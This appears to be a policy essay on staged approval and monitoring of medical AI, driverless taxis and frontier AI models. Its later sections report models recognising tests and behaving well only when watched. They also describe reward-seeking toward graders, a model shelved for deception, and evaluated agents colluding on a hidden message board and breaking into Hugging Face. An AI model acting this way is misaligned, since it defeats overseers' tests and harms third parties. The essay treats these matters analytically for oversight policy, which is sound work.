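To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Leib describes the sample as 10% of prescriptions each month, but *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published by Becker's Hospital Review, reports a weekly sample.

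If 100 patients have no serious event, that rules out only a rate above 3%, and 500 such patients would rule out a rate above 0.6%. This is weak evidence, but acne creams seldom do serious harm. Physicians who see the AI's prescription first may go along with it, as the radiologists did in the mammography experiment, which would inflate the agreement rate, so they should write down their own choice before they see it. The final stage could also miss a fault. If five of a month's prescriptions are wrong, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of including none of them.

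The agreement between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months, and the state does not endorse the product. Nolla is not allowed to exclude liability for harm from the AI's output in its terms of service, so the threat of lawsuits remains. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot approve a pilot alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must also sign.

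Staged release affected a dispute over the safety of an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal.

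That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it will not apply to the later ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months nobody had reported a serious incident, outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office had no robust evidence of benefit. The medical board only advises. Utah should require the board's written opinion before a pilot moves to a stage where patients receive prescriptions that no physician has seen.

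### Whether the people exposed have consented

Nolla's patients are adults who choose the app and give informed consent. Accepting terms of service would not be enough for informed consent. Millar and Heppner describe a study in which Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see how their emotions changed. The researchers treated users' acceptance of the data policy when they joined as consent, but critics disagreed. Nolla should tell its first patients plainly how few people have used the system.

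Taxi passengers can consent in the same way, although the company's staff may not feel free to refuse. The DMV must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, but the notice does not let pedestrians opt out.

If the authority cannot obtain consent, it can reduce the burden on the people exposed to the risk. It can require safety drivers until there is good evidence of safety, keep early trials away from schools, and make the company compensate injured bystanders even if they can't prove it was at fault. It should also choose a first district whose residents will be able to use the service, so the people who bear the early risk get some of the benefit.

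### Approving updates

The record from a staged release loses much of its value if the provider replaces the software halfway through. But if every update needed a full assessment, a provider would take months to repair a dangerous fault. Both EU and US law therefore let providers agree on some changes in advance.

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the same article excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file.

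In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The provider can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

Suppose a hospital replaces its laboratory equipment and the ward software starts to miss more patients. The provider retrains it on recent records from adult wards, with the same inputs as before. The approved limit is 8% of deteriorating patients missed. The provider tests both versions on 1,000 new patients who deteriorated:

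| Result | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 95 (9.5%) | 60 (6%) |
| Missed by this version only | 55 | 20 |

The last row comes from a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The retrained version is better overall, but it misses 20 patients whom the old one caught. If 12 of them had just had surgery, the provider should find out why the new version misses such patients before releasing it. The provider should also compare the two versions' false alarms in the same way.

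The provider can release the update if the FDA has approved a plan that covers retraining for new laboratory equipment and the update passes every test in the protocol. Without a plan, the provider must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A change that cuts missed patients by a third probably could, so the provider would need a new clearance.

In the EU, the exception in Article 43(4) may not apply because the software does not learn while in use. The general definition leads to the same result as the exception would if the first assessment planned for the retraining. But EU device law separately requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of a certified class III device. The provider might therefore be able to release the update immediately in the United States but have to wait for approval in the EU.

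If the provider also opens the software to patients aged 14 and over, the update needs a new assessment under both regimes, because it changes who the software is for. The provider should release the retrained software first and submit the change in age range separately.

Similarly, under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that wants to change a taxi's operating conditions must update its safety case and drive 25,000 more test miles. That distance helps find obvious problems but is far too short to measure injury rates.

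### Small changes that add up

A system can get steadily worse even if each update passes its test. Suppose a protocol lets each version miss up to half a percentage point more patients than the one before. Software that starts by missing 6% of patients could miss 8.5% after five updates, which is above the approved limit. The provider should compare every version with the one the authority originally approved, and with a fixed limit.

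Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will pass. If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 such updates passes is 51%. Fresh test records reduce this risk but do not remove it. A full reassessment every year would catch some of the updates that passed by luck.

The problem is harder for driverless taxis. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers about 15 million miles in four weeks. If the company updates the software every four weeks, no version will reach 272 million miles. Any statistical claim about deaths then combines miles driven by several versions, and the company has to argue that the miles driven by older versions are still evidence about the current one.

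### What monitoring must collect

In-service monitoring has to record how much people use the system as well as what goes wrong, because a count of ten injuries, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove.

| Information | Taxi | Ward software |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles by road type, weather and version | Patients by ward, age group and version |
| Harm | Injuries by severity and type of victim | Deaths and late treatment |
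| Early warnings | Hard braking, traffic violations, stranded cars, remote interventions | Ignored alerts, lost data connections, a changed mix of patients |
| Failures nobody noticed | Random recordings that people review | Random records of patients who triggered no alert |

California requires companies to report much of what is listed in the taxi column, including collisions, mileage, hard braking and stranded cars. The UN driving rules also require reports after release. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington. These notices are useful because they don't rely on the company noticing its own mistakes.

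If an alert from ward software leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient never deteriorates, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A provider that retrains the software on those records could teach it to stop raising its most useful alerts. Doctors should therefore review a sample of alerts and judge whether treatment prevented deterioration.

### Waymo's crash record

Some facts about a system emerge only from use. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, and random variation in the company's own count gives a 95% range of roughly 79% to 84%. The smaller IIHS study found a 68% reduction, for which the same calculation gives 60% to 76%. Neither range includes uncertainty about the human benchmark. The ranges don't overlap, which suggests that the choice of crashes and benchmark affects the result more than chance does.

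Waymo staff also published a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. The 95% interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

The record provides the least evidence about deaths. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely rule out an average death rate. Collisions involving Waymo's cars have killed people, though the cars were not always at fault. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. National statistics count such deaths regardless of who is to blame, so a fair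 comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

Waymo supplies the mileage and much of the crash data, and it changed its software many times over the period the data covers. Most of the miles were on city streets, since the company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Despite these weaknesses, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. The evidence is much less informative about dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

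### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall the next month. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix.

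The repair may still have helped, because the fleet was growing and people were watching for violations, both of which could have raised the number reported. NHTSA needs to know how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and what share of the time they fail to stop, before and after the update. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, but a child crossing in front of a bus depends on every driver stopping.

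Something similar happened with freeway closures. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a further incident on 5 November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280.

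On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred at the construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month it filed two more recalls, for closed freeway lanes and for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of recalled cars as 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes.

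The DMV was right not to wait for a collision. Waymo had already tried to correct a mistake that could kill road workers, and its cars made it again. The restriction was also narrow and left the city service running. To resume, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The DMV could check this by choosing 300 varied closures and sending the cars through them with a test driver on board. If the cars responded correctly every time, their failure rate in such closures would probably be below 1%.

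### When to suspend approval

An authority that waits for statistical proof of danger may wait too long. Over 100 million miles, average human drivers cause 1.1 deaths. A fleet would need at least four deaths over that distance before the authority could conclude, at 95% confidence, that it was worse than average. The authority should therefore act on causes as well as counts, and suspend approval for the conditions concerned when any of these is true:

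- The system has made a mistake that could kill, and the provider cannot explain it.
- A known dangerous mistake recurs after a repair.
- The system operates outside its approved conditions.
- The rate of harm exceeds the approved limit, overall or for a group such as pedestrians.

Suspension can cause harm too. If the IIHS figures hold, moving a million miles of travel from Waymo back to human drivers would add almost three crashes. A hospital that switches off its ward software needs extra nurses that same day. The authority should therefore normally restrict one road type, ward or software version before stopping the whole service. It has less reason to hold back when it cannot trust the provider's reports.

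### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over for safety and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said the staff had shown a video ending at the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger and the misrepresentation. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff who knew about the dragging had let the video "speak for itself", and that connection problems had probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly.

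Cruise withdrew its whole fleet and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA \$1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the same year.

In the 22 days before it acted, the DMV needed the facts to decide whether a full suspension was appropriate, and it depended on Cruise for them. A provider should have to send the authority the complete recording of any serious collision within a day, with a written account of every contact between the car and a person. California's 2026 rules define the car's data recorder as a device that stores sensor information for the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so the recording should continue until someone has attended to the injured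 and secured the car.

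## Assessing general-purpose models

The assessments of the driverless taxi and the ward software both start from what the system is for. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding agent, has no single purpose. Users can ask the same model to explain a blood test or how to make a nerve agent. Governments worry most about mass casualties, caused either by someone using a model to build a weapon or by a model acting outside its developer's control, and there are no accident statistics for either.

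In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out an early plan for regulating general-purpose models. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the technology spreads quickly. They wanted authorities to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing models before release.

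Legislators have since required much of the reporting but no licences. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable models since August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. In 2023 OpenAI was calling for licences, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

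### Choosing the models to assess

A provider's stated purpose is no guide to what a general-purpose model can do, so legislators count computing power instead. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California uses $10^{26}$, as does the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. A common estimate of the total is

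$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so it is above the EU threshold and below the Californian one.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts and cannot change it by describing the model differently. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If they cut it by two-thirds a year, developers could match a model trained today with $10^{26}$ operations in two years using about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, far below California's threshold.

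Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem and wanted the scope to reflect more than computing power. They defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities the models *could* have, and admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a law. Nobody knows whether a model has a capability until someone tests it, so computing power is best used to select which models to test. The test results should then determine which requirements apply.

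The filter misses specialised software. Anderljung and colleagues mention researchers who used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems to more targeted laws, so an authority should check that those laws exist.

Some proposals also base requirements on the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July FRONTIER text required an independent verifier only for companies with more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI development spending over three years. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company with \$4 billion in revenue could train an equally dangerous model without an independent verifier.

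### The Code of Practice

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested one. Providers therefore cannot obtain a presumption of conformity for these models. They can instead demonstrate compliance through a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission can still conclude that a provider using the Code has broken the law.

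The Code's safety chapter is mainly a process standard. A provider that signs it must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must define levels of risk in advance, test the model, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. It must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The provider normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, but it does not need the office's approval.

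This part of the earlier procedure also works fairly well for general-purpose models. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, just as an auditor can check how a taxi company handles fault reports. A familiar weakness is that a developer that writes its own framework can choose requirements it already meets.

### Thresholds without accident rates

The risk criteria for cars and medical devices mostly do not work for general-purpose models. There is no equivalent of a human driver to compare the models with, and an authority cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them.

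The July FRONTIER text borrowed a criterion from medicine, under which verifiers would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, and the developer could plausibly claim that the model's medical uses save more. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. Nobody can distinguish these two cases with present evidence, and the people killed may never have used the model.

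The result also depends on how a catastrophe is defined. The July text required at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in property damage, "in a single incident". This condition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as a hundred murders committed by different people with a model's help. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have the same condition but an earlier federal draft did not.

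A more workable approach is to set thresholds for capability. For example, a model might cross a threshold if a person with basic scientific training could use it to make a known biological weapon. The developer would then need to have specified safeguards in place before release. Testers can at least investigate whether a model crosses a threshold, whereas they cannot determine the probability of an attack. At present developers mostly choose the thresholds themselves, which gives them the same freedom as a carmaker that picks its own reference driver, so a public authority should set the thresholds instead.

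### Hazards without operating conditions

The hazard analysis described for the taxi's brakes also works for a model that takes actions. For instance, a coding agent can delete files when it should not, or continue a task after its user has cancelled it.

A chatbot's provider can't restrict operating conditions the way a taxi company can keep its cars off wet roads, because it can't limit what people ask. It can still limit who has access and which tools the model can use, and it can widen access in stages. These controls work only if the provider runs the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall them.

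### Testing for dangerous capabilities

To find out what a model could help someone do, testers can ask it expert questions about viruses, or give it a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. They can also run an uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it with only the internet.

A successful attempt proves that the model has the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have used poor instructions or given up early. If 50 novices try a task with the model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%, by the no-failure rule. At that rate, about 60 of 1,000 people who wanted to make a weapon could succeed. The assessor should ask what tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed, and whether they had removed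 its training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for someone who gets past it.

### Testing the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

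Testing against random requests would be misleading, because an attacker looks for the requests that get through. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a chance of

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 1%, unless the attacker can open more accounts. Real attempts are not independent either, since attackers learn from their failures and share what works. A better measure is effort: how many hours skilled attackers need to find a reliable way through, and how quickly the developer closes it. The assessor should test the filter and the account controls together, because the second can make up for weaknesses in the first.

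The tests then support a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the opportunity to cause one. The argument from inability is the easiest to check, but it stops holding as models become more capable. Anyone who publishes a model's weights has to rely mostly on that argument, because users can remove most safeguards by training the model further.

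### When a model recognises a test

An argument that a model will behave well depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

Training may make models more inclined to satisfy whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The run included no safety training, so the result may not apply to released models, but it suggests that a good assessment score can partly reflect this tendency.

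The effect on a test result can be large. If an agent takes a forbidden action in a share $r$ of real tasks, but recognises a share $a$ of tests and behaves well in all of those, the testers will measure

$$r_{\text{measured}} = (1 - a) \times r$$

If an agent's true rate is one in 1,000 and it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate will be one in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate will be one in 100,000. The assessor could correct for this only by knowing $a$, the share of tests the agent recognises, and the agent's output may not reveal that it has recognised a test.

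To make tests harder for a model to recognise, researchers can build them from records of real use. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or look for such signs in its internal activity and suppress them. For capability tests, they can train the model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep performing poorly on purpose. Developers can also design safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to evade them.

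Reading a model's reasoning can help an assessor detect whether it recognises a test, but this method may be getting less useful. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. The assessor should therefore treat good behaviour in tests as weak evidence unless the developer can show how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

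### Harm before release

A check at release cannot prevent harm that a system does before then. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

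According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the models involved included an advanced internal prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. Safeguards hide what a model can do, which is a reason to leave them off, but a capability test without them can itself be dangerous. Irwin describes an earlier incident in May, when OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about it for weeks before it became public.

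A rule that applies only at release would not have covered either incident. The AI Act, for example, generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. An authority could add gates earlier:

| Gate | What the assessor can check | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power, security, results from earlier models | What the new model will be able to do |
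| Before internal use | Isolation of the test environment, then capability and behaviour in limited tests | How the model behaves at scale, with real tools |
| Before release | Full capability and safeguard tests, record of internal use | How outsiders will misuse it |

The main objection to earlier gates is that they slow research, including research on safety. Developers also have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so before the first run an authority can demand a secure test environment but not full test results. Before each large evaluation, an assessor could use an earlier model and a team of human attackers to try to break out of the environment, and check that staff can cut off every agent at once. That would delay research far less than a full review of the model. A gate before training is harder to defend as a general rule, because the assessor would have so little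 evidence to assess.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Few people outside the developers have the skills and computing power to run these tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for government assessment would be limited by the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise recommends starting with government assessment, because no independent private market exists yet, and handing work to approved private assessors later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours private verifiers from the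 start.

In the meantime, developers have let in assessors on their own terms:

| | Anthropic (October 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

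These terms come from the companies' own announcements, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Assessors with an employee's access can notice what no document would show, such as engineers ignoring a warning. But they depend on an invitation from the companies, which could presumably stop inviting them. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. The July FRONTIER text gave verifiers access to unredacted records "at any time".

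Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, one of whom said they were told the problem was how they communicated with METR. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of the researchers blaming the company's near-term interests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whatever the reason, the law should protect employees who give information to an assessor.

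### Voluntary gates and informal approval

Developers sometimes stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

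The episode is good evidence that tests before release can find problems serious enough to stop a commercial product, but weaker evidence that companies can be left to control the process themselves. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have changed any of them. Some of its employees were "deeply concerned" about GPT-6 Astra, according to Irwin, but the company released that model anyway.

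The US government has also been approving models, though no law requires it. A presidential order in June set up voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and four members of Congress from both parties asked it to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

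This arrangement has the drawbacks of a licence without its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, as saying the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a clear process based on technical facts. Senators asked for a statutory framework in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

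### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Before release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A Democrat | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | A Democrat | The developer needs approval | Independent verifiers |
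| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two Democrats and a Republican | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own testing and reporting duties.

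The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have to justify the order at a hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If tests could neither confirm nor rule out a danger, the developer could release the model under FRONTIER but would have to wait under MONITOR's approval requirement. Tests of dangerous capabilities often leave doubt, so the burden of proof may matter more than the tests themselves.

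One advantage of FRONTIER's emergency power over a simple release licence was that it also covered development and internal use. The SAFE draft goes further and would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

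*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency authority would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so several generations of models could appear before the standards apply. Congress could shorten the gap by giving legal force to developers' existing frameworks until the government's standards are ready.

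### The case for and against licences

The case for assessment before deployment is especially strong for general-purpose models, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed any company's assets and published weights cannot be recalled. Supporters also argue that a developer that waits is at a disadvantage against its competitors, and that requiring a licence would hold them all to the same rule.

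Opponents have several good arguments. There are no validated tests for showing that a model is safe, so a regulator might refuse harmless models or approve dangerous ones. A 90-day review could last longer than a model remains its developer's best. Delay also harms organisations such as hospitals and software companies, which could have used a stronger model to find their own security flaws before attackers did. A US licence would not bind foreign developers who publish their weights abroad. A government could also use its approval power to favour political allies.

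The charge of regulatory capture is that large developers want licences to keep out competitors, such as start-ups that can't afford lawyers and test teams. The suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI called for licences early on and the 2023 paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (2026) in *AI leaders beg*.

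Companies can also capture a law by weakening it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated in Congress for being much weaker than FRONTIER, and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. To judge a rule, it is therefore more useful to ask whom it burdens than why its sponsor supports it. A licence that applied only to models above a high computing threshold, which are very expensive to train, would exclude few start-ups, but it would exclude many if it covered every company building on such a model.

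On balance, a licensing requirement seems justified, but only for models that cross a published capability threshold. The regulator would need its own testers, a deadline of a few weeks, and a duty to give reasons that a court can review. It should be able to approve a model for limited access when the evidence supports only that. Until it has enough staff to meet the deadline, it should examine fewer models but examine each one thoroughly, starting with any that will run as large numbers of agents inside the developer's own network.
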